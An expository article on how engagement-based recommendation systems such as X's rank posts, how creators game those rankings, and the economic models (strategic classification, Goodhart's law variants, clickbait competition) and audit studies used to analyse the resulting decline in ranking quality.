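# Gaming of recommendation systems and the decay of rankings

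## How engagement-based ranking works

Recommendation systems choose which posts, videos, products or songs each person sees on an online platform, and in what order. Most large social platforms use engagement-based ranking, which orders items by the reactions each will probably draw, such as clicks, likes, replies and shares. A high position brings attention and often money, so creators (anyone who supplies items, including sellers and musicians) have good reason to learn which reactions raise an item's position. Some respond by making better items. Others game the ranking by raising an item's score without improving the item to the same degree, and some buy or automate the reactions. Because platforms retrain their rankings on recorded behaviour, gaming can also change which items rank highly later. The order may then become a worse match for what people benefit from seeing, a decline called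 ranking decay.

How far gaming can go depends on how a platform computes the score. The most detailed public example is X (called Twitter until July 2023). Twitter released much of its recommendation code in March 2023, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* describes this as the first time a major platform had published its engagement formula. X released a rebuilt system in January 2026 and expanded the release in May. On 13 August 2026 it added the weights that the live system gives to different reactions, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like").

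### From thousands of posts to a few dozen

Scoring every post for every viewer would take too much computation, so platforms start building a feed with retrieval, a quick search for candidate posts. X (2026) describes two main sources of candidates in the README of its code repository. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the viewer follows, while Phoenix searches posts from all other accounts. One of Phoenix's two neural networks turns the viewer's features and engagement history into a list of numbers, and the other turns each post into a list of the same length. Phoenix then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to roughly estimate how well the post suits the viewer. The posts with the highest totals become candidates.

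*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, puts the pool at a few thousand posts. The system discards duplicates, the viewer's own posts, posts the viewer has already seen, posts by blocked or muted authors, and old posts. (Antipov gives the age limit as 48 hours; the walk-through found different limits for different sources and thinks a single figure too broad.)

The remaining posts go to the ranking model, which is also part of Phoenix. This model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern chatbots, and X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model by the AI company xAI. From the viewer's past actions and a candidate post, it makes about sixty predictions, such as how likely the viewer is to like the post, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, follow its author, mute its author, or report it. The other posts in the batch don't affect a post's predictions or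 its score, so X can reuse a pool of scored posts when someone refreshes the feed within three minutes.

According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster* (Li and Gao, 2026), the 2023 system started with roughly 1,500 candidate posts, about half of them from followed accounts. A simple statistical model thinned the pool, and then a neural network predicted reactions from several thousand features that engineers had defined by hand. X now says that it has removed all of those features and that the transformer learns relevance entirely from sequences of user engagement. If so, recorded behaviour is nearly the only evidence the model has of what a viewer wants, and the reliability of that record therefore matters more than it did in 2023.

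Facebook's feed works similarly. Meta's *Ranking and Content* describes a system that gathers the recent posts a person could see and predicts which ones they will find most interesting, using thousands of signals. Some signals come directly from likes, shares and comments, and others are inferred from behaviour.

### The weighted sum

Sixty predictions do not by themselves put posts in order. The ranking needs one number per post, and X gets it by weighting the predictions and adding them up:

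S = Σ w_k p_k

Here k is a type of action, such as a like or a reply, and p_k is the model's estimate of the probability that a given viewer who sees the post will take that action. X sets a weight w_k for each action, positive for reactions that should raise a post and negative for signs of dislike. The system multiplies each probability by its weight and sums the results over all actions (Σ) to get S, the post's score for that viewer. The same post will generally have a different score for another viewer. A few predictions are amounts instead of probabilities. For example, the model predicts time spent on a post in seconds, and each second has a weight of 0.004.

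The two factors differ in kind, as Li and Gao point out. Estimating p_k is forecasting, and the platform can check the forecast against what viewers do. Choosing w_k is a judgment by the platform about how much each reaction should count. Antipov gives these weights from the August configuration:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Quote | 5 |
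| Sending the post by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

Weaker signs of interest get lower weights: 0.4 for clicking on the post, 0.2 for following an external link, and 0.05 for opening a photo or video. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) relays the same figures for the main positive actions from a Business Insider report, and Li and Gao confirm that the reply weight is now 5, down from 13.5 in 2023. Platforms change such weights often, so any of these figures may be out of date. Twitter had already updated its 2023 file once by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute wrote about it.

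The weights in the table apply to the chance that the next viewer will like or report the post, not to counts of likes or reports. X's engineers explained this in a note they added to the code on 14 August. According to the note, reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so a report needs a large weight to have any influence on the score. Soon after the release, people were wrongly repeating that one report cancels 468 likes, a figure that comes from dividing 234 by 0.5. Hutchinson's article could lead readers to the same mistake, because it puts replies at around 5 points "per action".

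Suppose that a viewer has a 0.10 chance of liking a post and a chance of reporting it that is a thousand times smaller, 0.0001. The like term adds 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 to the score, and the report term subtracts 234 × 0.0001 = 0.0234. At typical rates, then, the report term cancels less than half of what the like term adds. The weights therefore reflect both how much X values an action and how often the action happens, so they can't be read as a simple list of X's priorities. A copied link gets a weight of 20 partly because few people copy links.

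Past reactions still affect ranking indirectly, because the model learned its probabilities from them. A report today can lower the scores that similar posts later receive in similar viewers' feeds. X says in its code comments that a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person who reacted, and that it counts for ranking only if the post reached that person in the home feed. Reports from a crowd that opened the post through a link in a group chat should therefore not have the same effect. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that coordinated reports could still influence training, moderation or other systems outside the formula.

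### Two posts compared

In an invented example, two posts compete for the same viewer. Post A is pleasant and easy to like. Post B is more provocative, and the model predicts fewer likes, four times as many replies, and slightly more people pressing "not interested". To simplify the arithmetic, the example sets every other probability to zero.

| Action | Weight | A: probability | A: contribution | B: probability | B: contribution |
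|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.0500 | 0.04 | 0.0200 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.0500 | 0.04 | 0.2000 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.0200 | 0.001 | 0.0200 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.002 | −0.0864 | 0.003 | −0.1296 |
| Score S | | | 0.0336 | | 0.1104 |

Post B wins with more than three times Post A's score. Among a thousand viewers like this one, A would get about 100 likes and B about 40, while two people would dismiss A and three would dismiss B. Ranking by likes alone or by fewest dismissals would therefore put A first. B wins because its 30 additional replies per thousand viewers, at a weight of 5, outweigh A's advantages in likes and dismissals. The negative weight still matters, since the two posts would tie if B's chance of a "not interested" rose from 0.003 to about 0.0048.

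Because the score is a weighted sum, any reaction can replace any other at a fixed rate. With the August weights, one percentage point of reply probability adds as much to the score as ten points of like probability, however many replies the post is already predicted to get. Li and Gao call this property engagement fungibility and propose scoring rules without it. At the 2023 reply weight, the rate was 27 to one. With that reply weight and the other weights unchanged, B would have led A by 0.33 instead of 0.08.

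Changing the weights does not always reorder the feed much. When Li and Gao put the August weights into their simulation of the 2023 ranking, the order of posts hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.995 with the old order). Posts that draw many reactions of one kind tend to draw many of the others too. But the weights decide the order of pairs like A and B, where one post draws more likes and the other more replies. The simulation included only four actions, none of them negative, so it probably understates how much the full set of weights can matter.

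### Adjustments after the sum

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists, in order, the adjustments X then makes to the scores. If a post's negative terms exceed its positive ones, the system compresses its score into a narrow range just above zero, below every other post. To help newcomers, the system can raise one post with fewer than 1,000 impressions, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. To stop one author from filling the feed, the system keeps the full score of the author's first post but only 62.5% of the second's, 43.75% of the third's, and so on towards a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow lose a quarter of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow. The last step spreads out posts that closely resemble one another, which lowers the total score somewhat.

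These corrections are fairly mild. Suppose A is an original post from an account the viewer follows and B is from one they don't follow. B's score drops to 0.0828, still well above A's 0.0336. If B is also its author's second post in the batch, its score drops to about 0.052. B would still rank ahead of A as the third post, and would fall behind only as the fourth.

When the viewer and the author of an original post follow each other, X adds 15 to the reply weight, making it 20. If this applied to A but not B, A's score would rise to 0.1836, enough to outrank B. The bonus is multiplied only by the chance of a reply, so it favours posts from mutual follows that the viewer seems likely to answer.

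The system selects 50 posts but shows only 35, which allows for losses in a final check. In that check, a separate set of visibility rules removes or hides posts that classifiers have labelled as spam, violent content and the like. Posts from strangers, meaning accounts the user doesn't follow, go through 26 additional checks. Some of the spam classifiers are designed to err on the side of catching too much, and X accepts that error more readily for strangers' posts. A post can therefore reach its author's followers and never appear in anyone else's recommendations.

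### Why platforms rank by engagement

Most platforms rank posts by predicted engagement instead of showing the newest first, mainly to improve retention, meaning whether people keep coming back. Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* reports that in experiments, people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently show substantially higher long-run retention and spend more time on the platform than people with chronological feeds. Teams inside a company often have targets for short-run engagement, but by Cunningham's account leadership cares most about retention and would generally give up a lot of engagement for a small increase in it. On this view, platforms predict clicks and replies as a way to improve retention, because clicks and replies can be observed within seconds, while it takes months to learn whether someone has stayed.

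Companies run most experiments of this sort internally, where outsiders cannot check them. An independent experiment by Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues, summarised by Nature Asia (2026), also found that X users engaged more with the platform when researchers assigned them to the algorithmic feed. The finding covers engagement but not whether users stay for years, so it supports only part of Cunningham's claim.

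In an interview in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, the researcher Jonathan Stray says that ranking by engagement is not always bad for users, since someone who returns to a product over months or years is probably getting something out of it. This seems right, but people can also return out of habit or because their friends are there, so retention alone does not show that a feed benefits them.

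The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that many companies tie employees' performance measures to engagement metrics, which encourages them to design for engagement rather than long-term benefit. The institute does not recommend a return to chronological feeds as the obvious solution, because they can also make the experience worse.

### Signals and value

An engagement signal is a recorded action, such as a like, a reply or thirty seconds of watching, that a ranking uses as evidence about an item. The ranking is meant to track value, such as the benefit a person gets from seeing the item. A platform can log billions of signals but never observes value directly, so a formula like X's works only as well as its signals indicate value.

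Engagement and quality often diverge even when nobody is cheating. Cunningham observes that engagement is negatively related to quality on many platforms, where the items with the most engagement include a good deal of clickbait, spam and misleading headlines. Platforms have found that they can retain more users by ranking on predicted quality as well as predicted engagement, which suggests that engagement alone is a flawed guide even to the companies' own goal.

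Research on X has found a similar gap. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* describes a February 2023 experiment with 806 participants. It compared the first ten tweets in each person's personalised timeline with the first ten they would have seen in reverse-chronological order. According to Li and Gao's summary, the personalised timeline amplified divisive content that users said they did not want. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reported a study that found that X's feed "mistakes outrage for interest". Ziv Epstein, who co-wrote the study, told 404 Media that the algorithm optimises for engagement and that not all types of engagement are alike.

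Replies, which decided the contest between A and B, are a hard signal to interpret. Li and Gao treat a reply as a sign of thought because it takes reading and writing, while a like takes one tap. Their data offer some support. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 46.4% of all replies, reposts and quotes for tweets linking to mainstream news outlets, and 33.0% for tweets linking to low-credibility sites. But people also reply to insult, to correct an error or to complain that the post is in their feed, and the formula gives these replies the same weight as grateful ones.

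Some platforms ask people what they want to see. Researchers writing for the Social Science Research Council describe working with Meta on an experimental version of Facebook's feed that responds to volunteers' direct feedback. Cunningham reports that earlier attempts by platforms had mixed results, and that users often expressed fairly positive attitudes towards nudity, bad language and partisan posts that the companies had expected them to reject.

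## What counts as gaming a ranking

Gaming a ranking is effort that raises an item's score without raising its value to the same degree. A creator can raise a video's score by filming it better, giving it a more enticing title, telling friends about it or buying likes. Buying likes is clearly gaming and better filming clearly isn't, but the enticing title and telling friends are harder to classify.

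Score and value have different units, so judging whether they rise "to the same degree" requires a common measure. The usual relation between the two can provide one. In an invented example, viewers rate low-scoring videos 3.5 out of 5 on average and high-scoring videos 4.0. A creator changes a video's thumbnail (its preview picture), which moves the video from the low-scoring group to the high-scoring one, while its own rating rises from 3.5 to 3.6. That rise in score normally comes with a 0.5-point gain in rating, but this video gained only 0.1, so the extent of the gaming is the remaining 0.4. Few efforts to raise a score would leave a gap of exactly zero, so gaming is a matter of degree. Platforms never observe value directly, so measuring the gap requires estimating value, for instance from surveys.

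Telling people about an item accurately and leaving them to react as they please doesn't count as gaming. A strict reading of the definition would include it, since emailing subscribers about a video doesn't make the video any better. But truthful publicity only brings people to the item. If they like what they find and the score rises, the increase is based on accurate evidence.

Gaming is a deliberate effort, so a mediocre song that becomes popular by luck may rank too high without having been gamed. Fraud, meaning deception for gain, only partly overlaps with gaming. Buying likes is usually both. Exaggerating a title is often gaming but seldom fraud, while someone who uploads another musician's song as their own commits fraud even if the song deserves its score.

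Other writers define gaming by what the designer intended. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) applies the word to methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules" but bring an unintended advantage. *From threat to opportunity* (Sax and Wang, 2025) applies it to attempts to manipulate a system's inputs for a better outcome than its design intended. The first definition excludes fake accounts, because they are dishonest. Both definitions also let the platform decide what counts as gaming, because it knows best what it intended. Defining gaming by value avoids that problem but requires deciding what value is.

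### Changing features at a cost

Hardt and colleagues built the standard formal model, strategic classification, around an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do better at school, so an admissions office could use the number of books as a predictor. Parents who know this can fill the attic with unread books to improve their child's chances of admission.

The model is a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each applicant. The Contestant sees the rule and may change an applicant's features from x to y at a cost c(x, y), for a payoff of f(y) − c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so the Contestant gains from changing a rejected applicant's features only if the change wins acceptance and c(x, y) is less than 2. The Jury's payoff is the share of applicants it classifies correctly,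 judged by their original features.

Suppose that strong students come from homes with at least 100 books, and that each extra book costs 0.04. If the Jury sets the bar at 100, a family with 51 books buys 49 more for 1.96 and gets in. A family with 50 would have to pay 2.00 and doesn't bother. The Jury can respond by raising the bar to 149. Then a family with 100 books buys 49 more, a family with 99 stays out, and the rule sorts applicants perfectly again. But every family with between 100 and 148 books has to buy books it doesn't need to keep the place it deserved. Similarly, when a trick becomes common, good creators have to use it too or fall behind.

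The bar was easy to set because the cost depended only on the number of books. For costs of roughly this kind, Hardt and colleagues give a fast method that comes close to the best possible rule. They tested it on review spam data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the cost estimates were imprecise. For arbitrary costs, they show that even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no efficient method can find even locally optimal rules in general, unless two classes of problems that researchers believe to be different turn out to be the same.

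Judging applicants by their original features rests on the strong assumption that no change ever makes anyone a better student. The model leaves out the case of parents who buy books and read them with their children. Applied to a ranking, it leaves out creators who respond to competition by making better items, which is what a platform most hopes for.

### Effort that improves the item

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, drop this assumption. In their model a person divides a limited budget of effort among several actions, putting x_j into action j. The evaluator can't see the effort, only features that result from it:

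F_i = f_i(Σ_j α_ji x_j)

α_ji measures how much a unit of effort on action j contributes to feature i. The function f_i always increases, though each extra unit of effort may raise it by less than the one before. The evaluator turns the features into a score, and the person spends effort wherever it raises the score most.

One of their examples is a restaurant on a review site that ranks by reviews and by the number of people who visit. The owner can pay for favourable reviews, pay people to check in, or improve the restaurant, which raises both measures. With invented numbers, and with returns that stay constant, an hour of effort might have these effects:

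| One hour spent on | Review measure | Visit measure |
|---|---|---|
| Paid reviews | +5 | 0 |
| Paid check-ins | 0 | +5 |
| Better food and service | +3 | +3 |

If the site ranks by reviews alone, an hour of paying for reviews adds 5 to the score and an hour of improvement adds 3, so the owner pays. If the site adds the two measures with equal weight, improvement adds 6 and either kind of payment still adds 5. The owner now does better by improving the food, even if the site catches nobody. Improvement still adds more with unequal weights, as long as the larger is less than one and a half times the smaller.

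If an hour of improvement adds only 2 to each measure, the owner does better by spending half an hour on each kind of payment, which adds 2.5 to both reviews and visits. No choice of weights can then get the owner to choose improvement, and neither can any other formula that rewards higher measures. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some weighted sum will bring about the effort the evaluator wants whenever the person can't swap it for other effort that does better on the measures.

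A weighted sum like X's is therefore not what makes gaming possible. Gaming depends more on how easily creators can raise predicted replies without writing posts worth replying to. But the theorem concerns one person whose options the evaluator knows, while a platform sets one formula for millions of creators with very different options. Creators also don't know exactly what their effort will do. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) adds this uncertainty by considering people who only partly understand the rule and how their features affect one another.

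### Goodhart's law and its variants

Economists call the underlying problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart's 1975 work on British monetary policy. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Goodhart's own, narrower version was that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a measure can weaken its link to the goal. The ranking examples below are invented.

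Noise alone is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. If a post's score is its true value plus a random error, the highest scores go partly to good posts and partly to posts the model happened to overrate. When value and error are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, a post that scores 4 points above average is typically only 2 points better than average. Higher-scoring posts are still better on the whole, but by less than the difference in their scores.

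Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a measure beyond the range where it tracked the intended goal. People usually watch a video longer when it interests them more, but the videos with the longest watch times might be recordings of rain that people leave playing overnight, for which an extra hour doesn't indicate more interest.

In causal Goodhart, whoever uses a measure breaks its link to the goal by intervening to raise the measure. Views may predict enjoyment because people choose what to play. If a platform autoplays videos to raise views, it gets more views, but a view no longer reflects a choice.

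Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose goals differ from those of the ranking's designer. A creator who learns that replies count heavily might end every post by telling people to type "yes" for part two, and get plenty of thoughtless replies. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this variant with Campbell's law, the principle that the more decisions depend on a social indicator, the harder people will try to corrupt it.

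Only the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law counts as gaming. Noise, extreme values or the platform's own changes can put poor items at the top of a ranking even when no creator is gaming it, so a bad post in first place is weak evidence of gaming. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category and that the original law wasn't about regressional error. The second point seems fair, since noise doesn't make any regularity collapse. Regressional error is still useful as a baseline for how much error to expect before anyone starts gaming.

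El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the amount of harm depends on the tail of the distribution of gaps between measure and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. Under their weak law, pushing the measure too far does nothing for the goal, and under their strong law it harms the goal. Long tails make such failures more likely. Engagement bought in bulk would plausibly produce very large gaps, and items with such gaps would collect at the top of a ranking, where most people look.

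### How far engagement departs from what users want

Sax and Wang, following Cofone and Strandburg, describe three layers of proxies in a system of this kind. On X, recorded behaviour stands in for a person's interests, predicted probabilities for what that person will do, and the weighted sum for value. Creators can most easily influence the recorded behaviour. But even if every reaction were sincere and every prediction correct, the weighted sum could still be a poor guide to value. Two studies of Twitter and X provide evidence on how poor a guide it is.

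*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports the audit of 806 Twitter users that Smitha Milli and colleagues ran in February 2023. They registered their hypotheses in advance and showed each participant the tweets from that person's personalised and chronological timelines, mixed in random order. Participants said how angry, sad, anxious or happy each tweet's author was, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives some of the differences between the engagement-based and chronological timelines in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the chronological tweets varied.

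| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The engagement-based timeline also had more partisan tweets and more hostility towards the other political side, both by 0.24 SD. Readers felt worse about that side afterwards (by 0.17 SD). Overall, they slightly preferred the engagement-based timeline's choices, so the last row of the table doesn't support the claim that engagement ranking gives people a feed they dislike. However, they liked its political tweets less than the chronological timeline's.

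Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person said they wanted. The re-ranked tweets were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because fewer came from the other side and they showed less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. So surveys are also an imperfect measure of value, at least if value includes hearing from opponents. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national election survey, and the audit covered only one point in time. If years of engagement ranking had already led people to write angrier tweets, the chronological timelines would contain those tweets too, and the comparison would understate the full effect.

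*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds with people's values instead of their opinions of single posts. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants answered a standard questionnaire covering 19 values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and installed an extension that collected their "For You" feed (chosen by X's algorithm) and their "Following" feed. Posts from the accounts people followed generally matched their values, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with those values.

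In an article republished by Stuff, the researchers trace this to replies. People mostly liked posts that fitted their values, but they often replied to posts that didn't, and the algorithm learned more from the replies. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to passages from the study quoted by 404 Media. The posts the algorithm amplified were more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans, apparently because Democrats objected more to the posts they replied to.

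The study by Epstein and colleagues was observational and couldn't test the effect of changing the weight on replies, so the explanation is an inference, though X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has largely confirmed it. Bier told 404 Media's readers in a post on X that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait (posts that provoke anger to get a reaction). He said a "15x boost" for replies to friends' posts then cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. In the published code, this bonus for mutual follows only quadruples the reply weight.

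Other experiments suggest that the gap isn't inevitable. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, in which participants set weights on the values they wanted to see. The resulting feeds differed substantially from engagement-driven ones. Northwestern University (2026) describes an eight-week experiment that randomly assigned 2,000 users of Bluesky, a social network with an open design, to one of three ranking algorithms. Diversifying the feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

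None of this research tested for gaming, and none of it can show why anyone wrote an angry post. Some people will have been trying to get replies, while others were just angry. The Twitter and X studies do show that on a platform that rewards replies, a creator can rise in the ranking by provoking people who would rather not see the post.

### Four hard cases

An exaggerated title is gaming, even on an excellent video, if it draws people with something the video doesn't contain, because it raises clicks without adding anything for the viewer. The video's quality does limit the harm, since people who came for the wrong reason may be glad they stayed. Gaming an item's score usually makes the ranking worse, but if the video had been ranked too low, the exaggerated title could move it closer to the place it deserves.

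If a post asks people to share it because a local hospital needs blood donors, this is honest promotion. People who share it want others to see it, which is what shares are used in the ranking to measure. It would become gaming if the author kept asking after the hospital had enough blood, or used the appeal to build an audience for something else. "Share if you love your mother" is a clearer case of gaming, because people can agree with the sentiment and share the post without thinking that anyone needs to see it.

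If ten creators agree to like everything the others post, the likes are fake engagement even if the posts are good, because the likes come from the agreement and not from interest in the posts. This holds even though no money changes hands and the accounts are real, unlike sybil accounts, where one party poses as many people. The case is harder to judge when the creators are friends who would like most of one another's work anyway, since it depends on how many of the likes would have come without the agreement. A platform has trouble working that out because both kinds of like look the same in its records.

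A seller who adds "hoodie" to a listing for a hooded sweatshirt improves the listing, because it helps shoppers who type that word find what they want. Adding the name of a famous brand that the seller doesn't stock is gaming. Even accurate keywords can serve readers badly, because they can make a site easier to find without making its articles any more reliable. *Disinformation optimised* examined 29 junk news sites between January 2016 and March 2019 and found that some of their highest placements on Google came from keyword combinations that filled "data voids", gaps in what people's searches turn up.

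### Who decides what is legitimate

Creators accused of gaming can reply that they are only doing what the platform rewards. A platform that gives replies ten times the weight of likes has little reason to complain when people write for replies. Influencers often see it this way. *Playing the visibility game* (Cotter, 2019) analysed online discussions among Instagram influencers and found that their pursuit of influence resembled a game built around rules in the algorithm. The definition of gaming from Hardt and colleagues requires the advantage to be unintended, so clickbait might not count if the platform foresaw it.

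This is a good argument about blame but a weaker one about what counts as gaming. By Bier's own account, X knew that angry replies were feeding people more ragebait, and a company that knows this and leaves the weights alone shares responsibility for what creators then write. But what a formula rewards can differ from the purpose it serves, and a misleading headline wastes a reader's time whether or not the platform foresaw it. Cunningham reports that platforms retain more users when they also rank by quality, which suggests that clickbait often fails the company as well as the reader. Calling something gaming therefore leaves open whether the creator, the platform or both should have acted differently.

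Caitlin Petre, Brooke Erin Duffy and Emily Hund make a different complaint, that platforms define gaming to suit themselves. They studied user guidelines and press coverage from three cases in which Google, Facebook and Instagram punished people for gaming. Schumann reports in *Platforms Can’t Settle on “Appropriate” Engagement-Boosting Practices* that they found these definitions to be vague and inconsistent and to largely follow the companies' commercial interests. The researchers use the term "platform paternalism" for companies posing as neutral umpires and treating those they punish as cheats.

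Petre gives an example in AdExchanger's *Why Google, Facebook And Instagram Are Being Hypocritical*. In May 2017 Facebook told publishers to stop writing clickbait headlines and to put a call to action in their posts instead. In December it announced penalties for "engagement bait", which included calls to action. Petre argues that platforms, which offer both free and paid routes to visibility, define gaming in ways that push creators towards the paid one. Sax and Wang describe companies that go further and sell advice on how to do better in their own systems. The credit-scoring company FICO charges people for insight into what affects their scores, and the dating app Tinder announced a paid coaching service to help users get better matches, but later dropped the plan. Sax and Wang argue that companies selling such advice have a reason to keep their systems hard to understand.

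The evidence is strong that platforms change what counts as gaming and make that decision alone. The evidence about their motives is weaker, because guidelines and news stories don't show why a company changed its mind. Facebook's reversal also has an innocent explanation. A call to action may be harmless when few publishers use it, but once everyone does, comments no longer indicate much interest. Goodhart's law suggests that some acceptable tactics will become gaming as they spread. Both explanations may be true, and a platform could still give notice of a change and explain it.

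If gaming is defined by value, whether a platform forbids or sells a tactic doesn't determine whether it is gaming, but someone still has to judge value in each case. Petre accepts that someone has to draw a line, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and wants more creators to have a say, especially those whose living depends on visibility. But creators have their own interest in where the line falls, and viewers, who are harmed by misleading rankings, would need a say too.

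## How competition among creators produces clickbait

The models by Hardt and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Raghavan have one person facing one evaluator. On a platform, creators also compete for a limited number of places, so the reward for gaming depends on what rivals do. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this contest by letting each creator improve an item, add clickbait to it, or do both. In their model, higher-quality items tend to contain more clickbait, and making gaming harder can lower the quality of what people consume.

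### The contest

At least two creators each make one item, choosing an amount of quality, q, and an amount of gaming, g. Both raise engagement, but quality benefits the user and gaming harms the user. (Gaming in general only has to raise an item's score by more than its value, so the model covers its worse forms.) Immorlica and colleagues apply the model to retweets, clicks and watch time. In the retweet version, making a tweet more sensational takes a few changed words, while making it better might take hours of fact-checking. Three formulas describe this version:

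- The user's utility is u = q − g/t + α.
- Engagement is M = q + g.
- The creator's cost is c = q + γg.

The user's tolerance for gaming is t, and the same tricks do less harm when t is higher. α is the utility of an item made with no effort. A unit of quality takes 1 unit of effort and a unit of gaming takes γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, so gaming always takes less effort than quality to raise engagement.

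Creators choose q and g before they know which user will arrive. The platform knows the user's tolerance and rules out any item that would give the user negative utility, because the user can get zero utility by leaving and won't consume anything worth less. It then recommends the remaining item with the highest engagement, breaking ties at random. Winning the recommendation is worth 1 to a creator, and creators bear their costs whether they win or lose.

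Suppose that t = 2, α = 1 and γ = 0.1, and that two creators each spend 0.44:

| Strategy | Quality | Gaming | Cost | Engagement | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly gaming | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.44 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Quality only | 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1.44 |

The gaming creator spends 0.2 on quality and 0.1 × 2.4 = 0.24 on tricks. The user's utility is 0.2 − 2.4/2 + 1 = 0, just enough to keep the user from leaving. The platform recommends this item because it gets almost six times as much engagement as the other item, although the user would get much more out of the other one.

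This comparison of two strategies does not describe an equilibrium, which is a state in which no creator gains by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. If both creators chose the "mostly gaming" item, each would win half the time, for an average profit of 0.5 − 0.44 = 0.06. Either could then win every time, for a profit of almost 0.56, by adding a little more gaming and just enough extra quality to keep the user. The rival would do the same, so no fixed choice is stable here, and in equilibrium creators vary their choices at random.

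Immorlica and colleagues calculate exactly how creators combine gaming and quality when all users have the same tolerance. With two creators and the numbers above, an item's chance of winning equals its cost, so creators break even on average. One time in five, a creator uses only gaming, up to 2 units. The rest of the time, gaming ranges from 2 to 3.33 units and quality from 0 to 0.67. Against a rival who follows this pattern, the "mostly gaming" item wins 44% of the time and breaks even. The quality-only item wins 4.4% of the time and loses 0.396 on average, so no creator in this contest makes it.

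### Why good items carry clickbait

In the example, the user will accept up to 2 units of gaming in an item with no quality. To use 2.4 units, a creator has to add 0.2 of quality, and to use 3 units, 0.5. Creators add only as much quality as the gaming requires, so the two rise together.

Immorlica and colleagues prove that if all users have the same tolerance for gaming, and gaming takes some effort, then at any equilibrium an item with more gaming never has lower quality than an item with less. When tolerance varies, they can guarantee this only among items aimed at the same group of users. The result would explain why excellent videos so often have exaggerated titles, since people will put up with the title if the video is good enough.

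The proof also assumes that users know an item's quality and the amount of gaming before they consume it. Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. It is a big one for clickbait, which often works because people can't tell from a headline what the article contains. A creator who can hide poor quality doesn't need to compensate users for the tricks, and users can end up worse off than if they had left. Creators may still have some reason to offer quality if readers remember being disappointed, but the model doesn't include repeat visits.

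Immorlica and colleagues tested the prediction using 1,730 Twitter users' answers to Milli and colleagues' timeline survey. They measured gaming by how angry a tweet's author seemed, on a scale from 0 to 4, and quality by the tweet's number of likes. The table gives the rank correlations between anger and likes, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the angrier tweet always has more likes.

| Tweets | Engagement-based feed | Chronological feed |
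|---|---|---|
| All | 0.131 | 0.086 |
| Political | 0.092 | 0.138 |
| Not political | 0.048 | 0.004 |

These correlations are all positive, and all except the 0.004 are statistically significant, but they are weak. Even at 0.131, a tweet's rank on anger accounts for less than 2% of the variation in its rank on likes. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that participants may have used the anger scale differently from one another, which would hide some of the relation. But the 0.131 for all tweets in the engagement-based feed is higher than the figure for either political or non-political tweets alone, so part of it probably comes from political tweets being both angrier and more liked, not from anything individual authors did.

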